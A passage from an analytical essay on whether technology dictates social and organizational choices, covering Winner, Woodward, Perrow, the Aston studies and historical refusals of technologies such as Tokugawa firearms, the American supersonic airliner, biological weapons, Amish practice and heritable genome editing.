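This is strong evidence that new owners are not enough, but weaker evidence that technology was the cause. Winner himself mentions the leaders' personalities, factional conflict, war and economic crisis. The Bolsheviks suppressed rival parties and independent trade unions, which running railways and power stations did not require. Winner also remarks that people whose survival is at stake do not tamper with the machinery they have inherited. This explanation is reasonable, but it attributes much of the pressure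 to the regime's enemies.

From 1950 Yugoslavia's government gave elected workers' councils authority over factories that used ordinary industrial equipment. Managers and party officials kept considerable influence, so the councils fell well short of Lenin's hopes. But the councils still had powers that Soviet workers lacked, which suggests that the machinery left some room for political choice.

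### Testing the theory

Winner says his theory could be tested by working out how much of the American federal budget, or of consumers' spending, goes to goals that people chose independently and how much goes to the demands of existing systems. He says this is not his present purpose and continues with the theory.

The budget figures would be weak evidence, because money for a power station could show either that voters are trapped by their dependence on electricity or that they like having it. A better test would be to list in advance organizations whose original purpose has ended, then count how many shrank, closed or found new work. Looking only at the survivors would greatly overstate how often reverse adaptation succeeds.

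NASA would only partly fit Winner's account. It found a new mission, as he would expect, when it won approval for the space shuttle in 1972. But its budget fell by nearly two thirds in real terms between 1966 and 1974, and it cancelled the last planned moon landings.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour depends on technology. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, raised money to fight polio and helped pay for the vaccine that largely defeated it. In 1958 it turned to birth defects. The charity had no large technical facilities to maintain, yet its staff and volunteers looked for a new mission, as NASA's staff did. Large technical systems may have more money and more dependants to help them, but the wish to survive seems common among organizations of all kinds.

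Winner limits the claims he makes for his theory. He invites readers to send him a list of truly voluntary changes and promises to reply "with a list in agreement." He also says that reverse adaptation is not universal, only likely to become more important as large systems spread. These concessions make the theory more believable, but they leave it with no prediction that could clearly fail, because almost any mixture of cases is compatible with it unless he estimates how often systems reshape their own goals.

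### Technology as legislation

Most reformers of the 1970s thought technology needed legislation. They wanted governments to predict risks, calculate costs and share them more fairly. Winner thought this useful but insufficient, because technology is itself a kind of legislation. A road network or a production line determines how people live and work for decades, much as a constitution does. He compares citizens to delegates who slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787, because they rarely debate technology in those terms.

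Winner suggests some principles for better designs, though he has little confidence that anyone will follow them. The people who will live with a technology should help plan it, and non-experts should be able to understand it. It should also be easy to change and create as little dependence as possible. These principles can conflict. A household with its own solar panels and battery depends less on a power company, but it may depend more on a distant manufacturer whose software nobody in the house understands.

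Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, distinguishes inherently political technologies from those with a flexible design, which people could have built in much the same form without the political effects. His most famous example of flexible design is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses, and therefore poor and black visitors, away from a public beach. Later scholars have disputed the story, partly because the rules already barred buses from those parkways. The general point does not depend on Moses's motives, since a low bridge stops tall buses in any case and a higher one would carry the same traffic.

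Inherently political technologies require a particular kind of authority, or at least fit it much better than any other. Winner's clearest example is the atomic bomb, which is so dangerous that those who have it must keep it under a strict chain of command. He treats solar energy as an example of the weaker relationship. Its supporters think it suits a democratic society better than coal, oil or nuclear power, but they do not claim that it makes a society democratic. He also asks whether authority needed inside a technical system has to spread outside it, since a country can guard its bombs under military discipline and still elect its government.

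The distinction between flexible and inherently political technologies corrects a tendency in the 1977 book to treat the requirements of large systems as if they were all alike. People can keep a flexible technology and change its design. If a technology is inherently political, they have to accept its form of authority, confine that authority, or do without the technology. But a system is easy to misclassify. Managers who say that a factory could not run without their present powers may be describing what the machinery requires, or only how they prefer to use it.

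### Doing without

Winner's last proposal is a way to find out what people depend on. He calls it "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. A group would agree in advance to give up, rather than destroy, a technology such as the car, television or telephone for a time. It would carefully record which habits, discomforts and needs appeared, then decide whether to take the technology back, and on what terms. Nordmann's *Epistemological Luddism* traces the roots of the idea to the political and artistic modernism of the twentieth century.

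During the oil crisis of 1973, several European governments banned most driving on certain Sundays to save fuel, and in doing so carried out something like this experiment. People walked, cycled and roller-skated on empty motorways, and many discovered that they could do without the car for a day. They learned much less about whether they could get to work without it. A short trial can show what people need while their homes, jobs and shops stay where they are, but not what they would need after ten years in which employers and shopkeepers had adapted too.

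The results may also depend on more than the technology. When most of New York lost power in November 1965, the night was generally calm. During another blackout in July 1977, the year Winner's book appeared, looters and vandals damaged about 1,600 shops. The city depended on electricity both times, but in 1977 it was also suffering from high unemployment and a heat wave. Someone who studied only one of these nights could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what happens when the power fails.

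Winner adds that the best experiments might be simply to refuse to repair systems as they break down. This is his least careful suggestion, because although he says he would not endanger anyone's life or safety, his examples of systems that society keeps propping up include water supply, sewers and electric power. If a city let these fail, the rich could move away or buy generators, while hospital patients and poorer families would bear most of the harm. The voluntary version is much better, because the people who take the risk have agreed to it and can stop. But it is easier to carry out with a television than with a power grid, so it works best on technologies that people could most easily give up anyway.

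## Whether technology dictates the form of organizations: Woodward to Perrow

Winner relied mainly on history and selected examples to explain how people lose control over technology. By the time he wrote, researchers studying industry had spent more than twenty years testing a narrower claim, that the technology a firm uses dictates how it organizes its staff. This is the organizational sense of "technological imperative", and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than any other version of the critics' thesis.

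### A hundred factories in Essex

Joan Woodward carried out the first large study at the South East Essex Technical College. According to the *Introduction* (2010) to a volume of essays in her honour, the college set up its research unit in 1953, partly with funds that came ultimately from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. Woodward had a degree in medieval history and no background in organization theory. In *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations* (2010), the American sociologist Charles Perrow thinks her lack of background may have helped her, because she had not absorbed the theories of the day.

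Those theories consisted largely of rules for managers, such as the rule that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people. Woodward wanted to know whether firms that followed the rules did better. Between 1953 and 1957 her team surveyed about 100 manufacturing firms. *Organization Theory* (van Niekerk, 1979) reports that these made up 91 per cent of the area's firms with more than 100 employees.

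The firms differed widely. In a 1976 review of the British research, Motta mentions production departments with two to eight levels of authority, and supervisors in charge of 80 or 90 workers. About half the firms had applied the textbook rules to some extent, but these were not consistently the successful ones. Neither size nor type of industry explained the differences.

A pattern appeared when the team grouped the firms by how they made things. In unit production, workers make single items or small batches to order, such as prototypes of electronic instruments. Mass production, which includes large batches, makes standard goods, often on an assembly line. In process production, liquids or gases flow through a plant, such as an oil refinery. Eighty firms fitted one of these types, and the rest combined several or could not be classified.

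| | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 24 | 31 | 25 |
| Levels of management (median) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Workers per first-line supervisor (average) | 23 | 48 | 15 |

Woodward ranked the types of production on a scale, with process production at the top because people can control it most fully and predict its results best. Firms higher on the scale had more levels of management, but supervisors oversaw the most workers in mass production. Mass producers also relied most on written communication and precise job descriptions.

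The team rated each firm's success by its profits, market share and reputation, among other things. The successful firms tended to have structures near the middle of the range for their type of production, so a successful unit producer would probably have three levels of management rather than two or four. "There can be no one best way of organizing a business," Woodward concluded. But her figures suggested that there might be one best way for each type of production, so her conclusion contradicts Taylor less than it seems to.

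### Why the pattern looked like an imperative

Woodward wrote that different technologies impose different demands, which a firm has to meet by organizing itself appropriately. An owner can run a refinery with three levels of management, but a badly organized firm will probably have higher costs or slower deliveries than its competitors, lose customers, and eventually have to reorganize or close. Competition thus explains why firms that already use the same technology come to resemble one another, whereas Ellul had used rivalry to explain why people adopt a technique.

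Woodward's survey is good evidence that a firm's structure is related to its production system, but weak evidence that an unsuitable structure harms the firm. Firms whose structure was far from typical for their type of production were less successful, but they were still in business. Tariffs and price agreements protected many British manufacturers in the 1950s, so a firm might survive for years with an unsuitable structure. Success may also have influenced structure, because a profitable firm can afford to hire the managers it lacks.

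Woodward's case studies are more persuasive about cause because they followed firms that changed their technology. Motta describes companies whose organization changed when they moved from unit or process production to batch production. The strain was greatest for supervisors and middle managers, whose responsibilities began to overlap with those of new planning and control departments.

Woodward's group did not propose a general law. Woodward also held that a firm's technology depends on what it wants to make and for whom. So owners who dislike large hierarchies can take custom orders instead of competing in a mass market, if there are enough customers for such work.

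British coal mines allowed a more direct test because the organization varied while the technology stayed the same. In the 1950s Eric Trist and his colleagues at the Tavistock Institute in London compared two groups of miners who used the same equipment in similar conditions. In one group, each man had a single task and each shift did only one part of the mining cycle. In the other, the men shared the tasks and the bonus and decided among themselves who did what. The self-organizing group produced 95 per cent of what its coal face could yield, compared with 78 per cent for the conventional group, and its members were absent less than half as often.

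Trist concluded that technology limits the possible structures but does not dictate which one an organization adopts. Two groups are a small sample, but they are enough to show that one technology can work under two forms of organization. The nationalized coal industry was slow to copy the more productive form, and it had no domestic competitor to force it to.

### How many surprises the work contains

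Woodward's types do not apply to a school or a hospital. In *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967), Perrow proposed a scheme that would apply to both. He defined technology as whatever people do to an object to change it, with or without tools, and the object could be a person. This definition is nearly as broad as Ellul's "technique", although Perrow, unlike Ellul, did not restrict it to efficient methods.

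Perrow asked how many exceptional cases come up in the work, and whether people can solve them by a known, logical procedure or have to rely on experience and guesswork. Combining the answers gives four kinds of organization.

- **Few exceptions, analysable:** a mill that makes ordinary steel in bulk.
- **Many exceptions, analysable:** a firm that builds heavy machinery to order, where engineers can calculate what each new design needs.
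- **Few exceptions, hard to analyse:** a works that makes fine glass, where craftsmen correct a bad batch by feel.
- **Many exceptions, hard to analyse:** an aerospace firm developing a new kind of craft.

He expected central planning to work well in the steel mill, but thought the machinery firm would have to give more discretion to its engineers, the glassworks to its supervisors, and the aerospace firm to both. In the same year the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence. Bank branches have pooled interdependence and can follow common rules. The stages of an assembly line have sequential interdependence and need a schedule. An airline's mechanics and its flight operations have reciprocal interdependence and must keep adjusting to each other.

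Van Niekerk notes that there was little direct evidence for Perrow's scheme. The scheme also leaves more room for choice than the word "imperative" suggests, because the number of exceptions depends partly on what people decide to notice. If the staff of a home for young offenders believe that all the children need the same discipline, they will meet few exceptions, while the staff of another home with the same kind of children will meet many if they consider each child's history. By Perrow's definition the two homes have different technologies, but each technology depends on a view of children that somebody chose.

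The scheme fits Woodward's results only roughly. In his 2010 essay, Perrow summarized them, "to put it crudely", as showing that routine processes allowed centralized control and nonroutine ones required decentralization. But process production was the most predictable of her types, and its staff had more loosely defined duties than staff in mass production. A likely explanation is that in a refinery the equipment does the routine work and people mainly handle the exceptions.

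### Size as a better predictor

In the 1960s Derek Pugh led a group in Birmingham, at what became the University of Aston, that set out to measure organizations more exactly. The Aston group studied 52 of them, including factories, shops, offices and a water department, all with more than 250 employees. One of its main scales was the "structuring of activities", which is high if specialized jobs, standard procedures and paperwork fix most of what employees do. Another measured technology by how automated and rigid the flow of work was.

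The structuring of activities had a correlation of 0.69 with size and 0.34 with technology. Squaring these figures shows that size alone can account for about 48 per cent of the variation in structuring, and technology alone for about 12 per cent. The centralization of authority depended mostly on how far an organization relied on others, such as a parent company. When the group looked only at the 31 manufacturers, size still mattered far more than technology.

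Woodward found no relationship between a firm's size and its type of production, so size cannot explain her results. Size should still matter, because if every manager can direct eight people, 64 workers need two levels of management, 512 need three and 4,096 need four, whatever they produce.

David Hickson, Pugh and Diana Pheysey suggested in 1969 that both studies could be right. In their data, technology was related mainly to the proportions of employees in jobs close to production, such as inspection. In a small firm nearly everyone works close to production, so its technology affects the whole structure. In a large one, specialist departments and paperwork separate senior managers from the machines. Woodward had included firms with as few as 100 employees, while the Aston organizations were larger.

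Other researchers repeated both studies, with mixed results.

- **In favour of Woodward:** Edward Harvey (1968) studied 43 industrial organizations and largely confirmed her findings. So did William Zwerman (1970), with 55 firms around Minneapolis, except that he found no link between technology and the number of workers per supervisor.
- **In favour of size:** Hinings and Gloria Lee found the Aston pattern again in nine manufacturing organizations. John Child and Roger Mansfield (1972) did so in 83 British organizations from six industries. Their organizations had 1,542 employees on average, compared with 3,370 in the Aston study, and some links between technology and structure were stronger in the smaller ones, much as Hickson had suggested.

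Donaldson (1976), in *Woodward, Technology, Organizational Structure and Performance*, reviewed the dispute, criticized Zwerman's study in detail and concluded that later research had disconfirmed Woodward's thesis. This verdict is too sweeping if it covers all her findings, because a modest claim about the people nearest the machines still holds. Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, studied 95 New Jersey firms and described as widely replicated her finding that supervisors have the most workers in mass production. They looked for an explanation in task variety, size, complexity and automation.

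Size may itself be partly an effect of technology. Howard Aldrich (1972) reanalysed the Aston figures and argued that an organization first chooses its technology and then needs a certain number of people to run it. A car maker that adopts an assembly line can hardly stay at 50 employees. Pugh and Hickson replied that figures collected at one time cannot establish what caused what. This is correct, but it also means that their figures cannot show that size is the cause.

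In a 1970 follow-up study, Kerr Inkson and his colleagues compared 14 organizations at two points, four to five years apart. They suggested that structure works like a ratchet, so that an organization adds rules and specialists as it grows but does not drop them when it shrinks. If they are right, a firm that has shrunk has more structure than its size requires and can still survive.

### What markets tolerate

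John Child argued in 1972 that the debate had left out the people who make the decisions. In his view, statistical models explained organizations "at one remove" because they linked size or technology directly to structure. The people who hold power in an organization, whom he called the "dominant coalition", decide how to structure it. They also have some say over the pressures on them, since they choose which markets to enter and what level of performance is good enough.

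Child's argument depends on how well a firm can survive in its market with an unsuitable structure. Suppose such a structure adds 3 to the costs of two firms, each with sales of 100. In a comfortable market, a firm that would otherwise earn a profit of 10 still earns 7, and its owners may accept the lower profit to keep control in the family. In a harsh market, a firm that would otherwise earn 2 loses 1 every year and will have to change.

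This also affects the finding about size, because managers who dislike the effects of size can split a large company into small, largely independent units. In the Aston figures, size leaves about half of the variation in structure unexplained. History and measurement error must account for part of that half, so choice cannot account for all of it.

Van Niekerk fairly objects that Child says little about why powerful people prefer one structure to another, or about the people who have to respond to their decisions. A fitter whose managers freely chose a hierarchy of six levels has no more say than one whose managers had no alternative. But the fitter's union can argue with managers who had a choice, which would be pointless if competitors would ruin any firm organized differently.

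Child's reasoning could be tested by comparing industries. If competition enforces the technological imperative, firms with the same technology should differ less in structure where competition is fiercer. A survey that includes all kinds of industries will miss this pattern because it averages firms protected from competition with firms exposed to it.

### Systems that need opposite kinds of control

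Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) concerns a penalty that comes from the technology itself rather than from competitors. The book grew out of his work on the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but another instrument led them to believe the reactor system held too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

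Perrow thought such accidents result from two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see at the time, whereas the steps in a linear system follow a familiar order. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other quickly and there is little slack to absorb a failure. Looser coupling gives people time to stop and try something else. As *Theorizing about organizations* (2019) summarizes his analysis, organizations that combine high complexity with tight coupling are the most vulnerable to disaster.

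| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Most assembly plants: either kind of control works | A dam: centralized control |
| Complex interactions | A university: decentralized control | A nuclear plant: needs both kinds at once |

Complex systems need decentralized control because only people close to an unexpected failure can investigate it, and they need freedom to experiment. Tightly coupled systems need centralized control because there is no time to experiment, and everyone must immediately carry out a prepared response in the right order. Perrow argued that an organization cannot do both, so no structure can make a complex and tightly coupled system safe. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, although they may be rare. Extra safety devices help less than one might hope because they add parts that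 can interact.

Woodward had looked for the organizational structure that each technology requires. Perrow reversed the usual form of the technological imperative by arguing that some technologies have incompatible requirements that no structure can meet.

### Whether such systems can be safe

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began to study organizations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They examined aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power company that operated the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. On a carrier, officers gave orders by rank in quiet periods. During flight operations people deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick added that long training in shared habits lets people act independently but consistently. If these researchers are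 right, Perrow was wrong to think that an organization must choose one kind of control.

Perrow's defenders replied that a carrier is a poor analogy for a reactor, because a pilot who cannot land can usually circle and try again. The navy also pays for constant training and spare staff without having to sell its services at a competitive price, while an electricity company may be tempted to economize on both. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear weapons system, expecting its record to support the high-reliability researchers, but he found a series of near-disasters that fitted Perrow's theory better.

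A good record over a few years proves little about rare disasters. A system with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. But no American commercial reactor has suffered another meltdown since 1979. After the accident, companies redesigned control rooms and improved operator training, so organization evidently made some difference. Perrow's claim is well supported if he means that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but his four categories cannot show how much good organization can reduce it.

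Engineers can sometimes change a system's category as well, by loosening its coupling. A tank between two stages of a chemical plant gives operators time to think when the first stage fails, though the chemical in the tank may be dangerous. The owner has to pay for the tank, so a system may stay tightly coupled because of cost rather than technical necessity.

Perrow believed that societies had a choice about such systems, but that powerful people made it and often imposed the risks on others who had little part in the decision. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting some other technologies, and tolerating and improving the rest, including air travel and chemical plants. His view of power also explains why he objected to blaming operators. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island named many causes but called inappropriate operator action the major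 factor. He thought such a finding drew attention to the people in the control room, who had a few minutes to interpret contradictory signals, and away from the executives and officials who had years to decide whether to build the plant.

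## Cases in which societies limited or refused a technology

If the strongest claims about lost choice were right, Perrow's advice to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons would be pointless, because people would sooner or later adopt anything that works. Lasting refusals are evidence against these claims, though refusing a useless technology proves nothing. The evidence is much stronger if the technology offered a real advantage, if rivals already had it, and if the refusal lasted even though nobody could be sure that others were keeping to it.

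### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous case comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese matchlocks in the 1540s. In Perrin's account, as Kirkus Reviews summarized it, guns had prevailed over swords by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese abandoned guns for more than 200 years. Perrin took this as proof that people can give up a technology they have adopted. He also thought it showed that a country can be prosperous and civilized without economic growth. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved that.

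Japanese historians have since rejected much of the story itself. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects some of their figures. In 1745 the villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households, and by 1836 they had 586 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639. Villagers used guns mainly to hunt or to protect their crops from boar and deer. Peasants and lords mostly kept to an informal understanding not to shoot at each other.

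The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, restricted the manufacture and improvement of guns. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), gunsmiths needed official approval for their orders, and some received a stipend whether they made guns or not. Production in Sakai fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to 500 or fewer a year by about 1700. The Japanese had known of the more modern flintlock since 1643, but it never spread. Warriors turned marksmanship into a martial art and carried decorated matchlocks in processions.

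This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a better method is adopted automatically, though a farmer who only wanted to frighten boar had little use for a flintlock. It is weak evidence against the rivalry argument, which assumes a conflict that neither side can risk losing. The shoguns had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to rearm. They also had a selfish reason for restraint, since new guns might have helped a disloyal lord overthrow them.

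In July 1853 four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports the following year. British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, and a Western fleet destroyed the coastal batteries at Shimonoseki in 1864. The two domains that had been attacked bought modern rifles and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. Money troubles and discontent among the warriors also weakened the shogunate, but its military backwardness, which had done it almost no harm for two centuries, had suddenly become very dangerous.

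### The American supersonic airliner

Competition with Concorde led the United States to start its own supersonic airliner program but was not enough to save it. *Advice and Dissent* (2019) describes how officials in Washington became worried about Concorde in 1963, particularly after Pan American announced options on six of them. Within days of receiving the officials' report, President Kennedy asked the country to pay for an American rival and "maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft."

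By 1971 the U.S. supersonic transport project was expensive and unpopular, partly because of sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. On 18 March the House of Representatives voted 218 to 204 against further funds and then confirmed the decision 215 to 204, as N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. The Senate also rejected the aircraft, 51 to 46, although President Nixon had telephoned a wavering senator to plead for his vote, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. In May the House approved funds after all. Nixon urged the Senate to do the same, citing the workers' skills and the nation's technological leadership, in the American Presidency Project's *Statement about House Approval Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*. The Senate refused again, 58 to 37, as The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) recorded.

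Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued to develop supersonic airliners and gained very little. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* puts the total at 20 Concordes and 17 Soviet Tu-144s, all heavily subsidized. Meanwhile, Boeing sold its subsonic 747 around the world. Presidents of both parties had wrongly assumed that a country without a supersonic airliner would fall behind.

National Security Journal notes that no American supersonic airliner has entered service in the 55 years since Congress refused to fund one. Nobody had to check compliance, because a country cannot hide an airliner. Companies could still have built one with their own money. The refusal lasted largely because hardly anyone wanted to do so, since for decades no company expected to make a profit.

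Ellul could cite this case in support of his argument, since the airlines chose the aircraft that carried passengers more cheaply. If so, efficiency and national rivalry favored different aircraft. Kennedy backed the uneconomic one because other countries were building one, and a government that had considered only the cost per passenger would probably never have started.

### Biological weapons

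In November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and it soon destroyed its stocks. It already had nuclear weapons, and American officials worried that germ weapons would mainly help poorer countries that could not afford nuclear ones. Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty against them. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

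At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own germ weapons programme. By Leitenberg's count, the programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven were reserve plants that could together have started producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. The director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but denied it to Western leaders, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992.

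The Soviet decision matches the earlier example of two states, in which each gains by adopting a technique even if the other abstains. The American decision does not fit that example, because the premise that only the same technique can offset a technique was false in this case. By 1990 the American government knew that its main rival had broken the treaty, and it responded with diplomatic pressure instead of a new weapons programme. It could do so because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack and, as Leitenberg notes, the Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska.

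Rivalry also explains the Soviet programme less well than one might expect. The programme began in 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had one, and it expanded just after the Americans had stopped. American agencies had sent the Soviets false reports of a secret American programme through a double agent, which might have led Soviet leaders to believe that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that these reports did not influence the decision. He credits a small group of senior scientists, officers and military-industry officials with keeping the programme going. This group resembles Winner's organizations in search of a mission at least as much as a government with no alternative.

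The treaty now has 189 parties but still no independent inspection body, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Inspection would be difficult in any case because, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains, a country with a large pharmaceutical industry has equipment and expertise that could also serve a weapons programme. Russia says it has no such programme, but its three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote. The American refusal has lasted for more than fifty years, but nobody can say with confidence how many other governments have complied with the treaty.

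### Amish communities

The Amish, a Christian group with about 400,000 members in North America, refuse technologies that their neighbours use every day. Each congregation of some 25 to 40 families has its own rules, which its members review twice a year before communion. They judge a device more by what it would do to the community than by whether it is modern. Most Amish may ride in a car but may not own one, because car owners would spend more time away from their families and neighbours. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, church leaders forbade telephones in the home around 1910 but later tolerated shared ones in small sheds outside. Many Amish workshops run on diesel engines or compressed air, although their owners refuse electricity from the public grid.

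Amish decisions about technology come closer than any other case to the deliberate choice that Ellul thought impossible. Many Amish farmers still plough with horses, although they have seen what tractors can do on their neighbours' land. They accept efficiency within limits. An Amish carpenter may use the fastest saw the rules permit, but the congregation first decides what those rules should protect.

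Commercial pressure has led the Amish to change some of their rules. In the late 1960s, dairy companies told farmers in Lancaster County that they would no longer collect milk in cans, only from refrigerated tanks. A farmer without a tank would have lost his main income. The Amish leaders allowed the tanks on condition that farmers cooled them with diesel engines instead of the usual grid electricity and did not let the companies collect milk on Sundays.

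Amish neighbours can easily see a car or an electric cable, and congregations shun baptized members who persistently break the rules, but a smartphone in a coat pocket is harder to detect. The Amish have refused cars and grid power for about a century, and their population has been doubling roughly every twenty years because families are large and most children join the church. Economic competition has not eliminated them, though it has helped push many of them out of farming and into workshops. They are also pacifists who live under the protection of a heavily armed state. Their survival shows that a community can refuse what its economic competitors use, but it is weak evidence about whether a country without a protector could do the same.

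### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2021 Chinese criminal law has explicitly banned implanting edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

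A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The United States blocks clinical trials of the procedure indirectly. Since December 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for them. Britain bans implanting edited embryos outright. South Africa adopted research guidelines in 2024 that seemed to leave room for the procedure, although its health legislation appears to forbid it.

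So far people have given up little by refusing heritable genome editing, and no country has fallen behind by obeying the ban on it. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and implant a healthy one. A government that hoped to produce cleverer soldiers would have to wait about twenty years for them, and nobody yet knows how to produce them, because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence.

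Compliance is hard to check, since He Jiankui's clinic looked like any other and he kept the pregnancy secret for months. Officials found out largely because he wanted recognition, and a doctor who did not want it might escape notice. Eight years is also a short time to judge the ban by. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research that could lead to edited babies. If embryo editing becomes safe and prevents common diseases, competition among clinics for patients will put more pressure on the ban than competition among armies has.

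### Dafoe on local freedom and long-run selection

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, offered a way to reconcile such refusals with technological determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that those who stress human choice and those who stress the force of technology may both be right, because they study history on different scales.

1. Within one community or a few decades, people can often choose between technologies, and historians who look closely will find them choosing.
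2. Societies also compete in war and trade.
3. Those with more effective technologies and institutions tend to conquer the others or outgrow them, or the others copy them.
4. Over long periods, the arrangements that survive are therefore mostly the effective ones, whatever people originally wanted.

Dafoe called the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Unlike Ellul's automatism, it does not require anyone to choose by efficiency alone. A village that rejects a machine for excellent reasons is still vulnerable to a neighbour that used the machine to pay for an army. Dafoe returned to competitive pressure in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a paper with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel on the internal structure of states.

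Japan fits the argument best. Its rulers could neglect new weapons while distance protected them, but after foreign fleets arrived, the domains that rearmed defeated the government. The Amish fit the first step of the argument and, in the case of the milk tanks, the third. The supersonic airliner also fits, because selection can eliminate a technology as well as spread it, and here it favoured the country that had refused. The American renunciation of germ weapons fits less clearly, because the rival that cheated gained no visible advantage. Genome editing is too recent to count as evidence for or against the argument.

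If a refusal that ends confirms Dafoe's theory, and one that lasts only means that selection needs more time, no case could count against it. The theory is testable only if someone first specifies how strong the selection pressure is and how soon it should take effect.

A more serious objection is that selection may be too weak or too slow to determine the outcome. If refusing one technology reduces a country's growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.9 per cent, its economy will be about 5 per cent smaller after fifty years than it would otherwise have been, and about 18 per cent smaller after two centuries. A civil war or a run of bad governments could easily matter more. If a refusal halves growth to 1 per cent, the loss is about 39 per cent after fifty years and 86 per cent after two centuries. Selection may therefore be strong enough to make a country industrialize without determining which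 aircraft it builds or how it generates its electricity.

Dafoe could reply that a few technologies matter much more than this because they decide wars, as modern guns did in Japan. That is sound, but it limits his argument to those technologies. He could add that governments copy successful rivals long before they themselves collapse. But then his argument depends on what governments believe, and they can be mistaken, as Kennedy was about Concorde.

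It is also easy to exaggerate how much societies have converged in the past. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas points out that if only societies that developed certain technologies count as civilizations, then all civilizations will inevitably have developed them.

### When refusal has lasted

| Refusal | Benefit given up | Did rivals have it? | Could others check? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
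| Japan: new military firearms | Small until foreign fleets came, then large | Abroad, but not at home | Partly, through licences and control of gunsmiths | About two centuries, until 1853 |
| United States: public money for a supersonic airliner | Faster flights, at a high cost | Yes | Easily | Since 1971 |
| United States: biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Yes, the Soviet Union secretly | Poorly | Since 1969 |
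| Amish: cars and grid power | Considerable | Yes, their neighbours | Easily, within a congregation | About a century, with revisions |
| Most countries: heritable genome editing | Small so far | No country permits it openly | Poorly | Many bans predate 2018 |

In these cases, efficiency alone did not force a society to adopt a technology when it faced no dangerous rival. The Amish are the clearest example because they gave up a large benefit they could see for themselves. Rivalry put more pressure on societies to adopt a technology, but only when going without it could lead to serious defeat. American leaders faced rivals over both the airliner and germ weapons, but they could still refuse them because they lost little by giving up the airliner and had another defence besides germ weapons. The shoguns had no such alternative for defending against warships.

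Inspection mattered less than one might expect, since the United States kept to its decision to give up germ weapons even after it had caught the Soviet Union cheating. Inspection helps most when each side would abstain only if it could trust the other. A country that prefers to do without a weapon whatever its rival does has no need, for its own sake, to inspect anyone. Inspection might still have restrained the Soviet Union, which had a great deal to hide.

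These cases do not show how often refusal succeeds, because people remember some refusals much more readily than others. Suppose societies have tried to refuse 100 technologies and 20 of these refusals lasted. If historians describe half of the lasting refusals and a tenth of the failures, readers will know of 10 successes and 8 failures and may conclude that refusal usually works. The historical record can also understate how often refusal succeeds, because people who reject an idea before anyone has built a prototype leave little for a historian to find.

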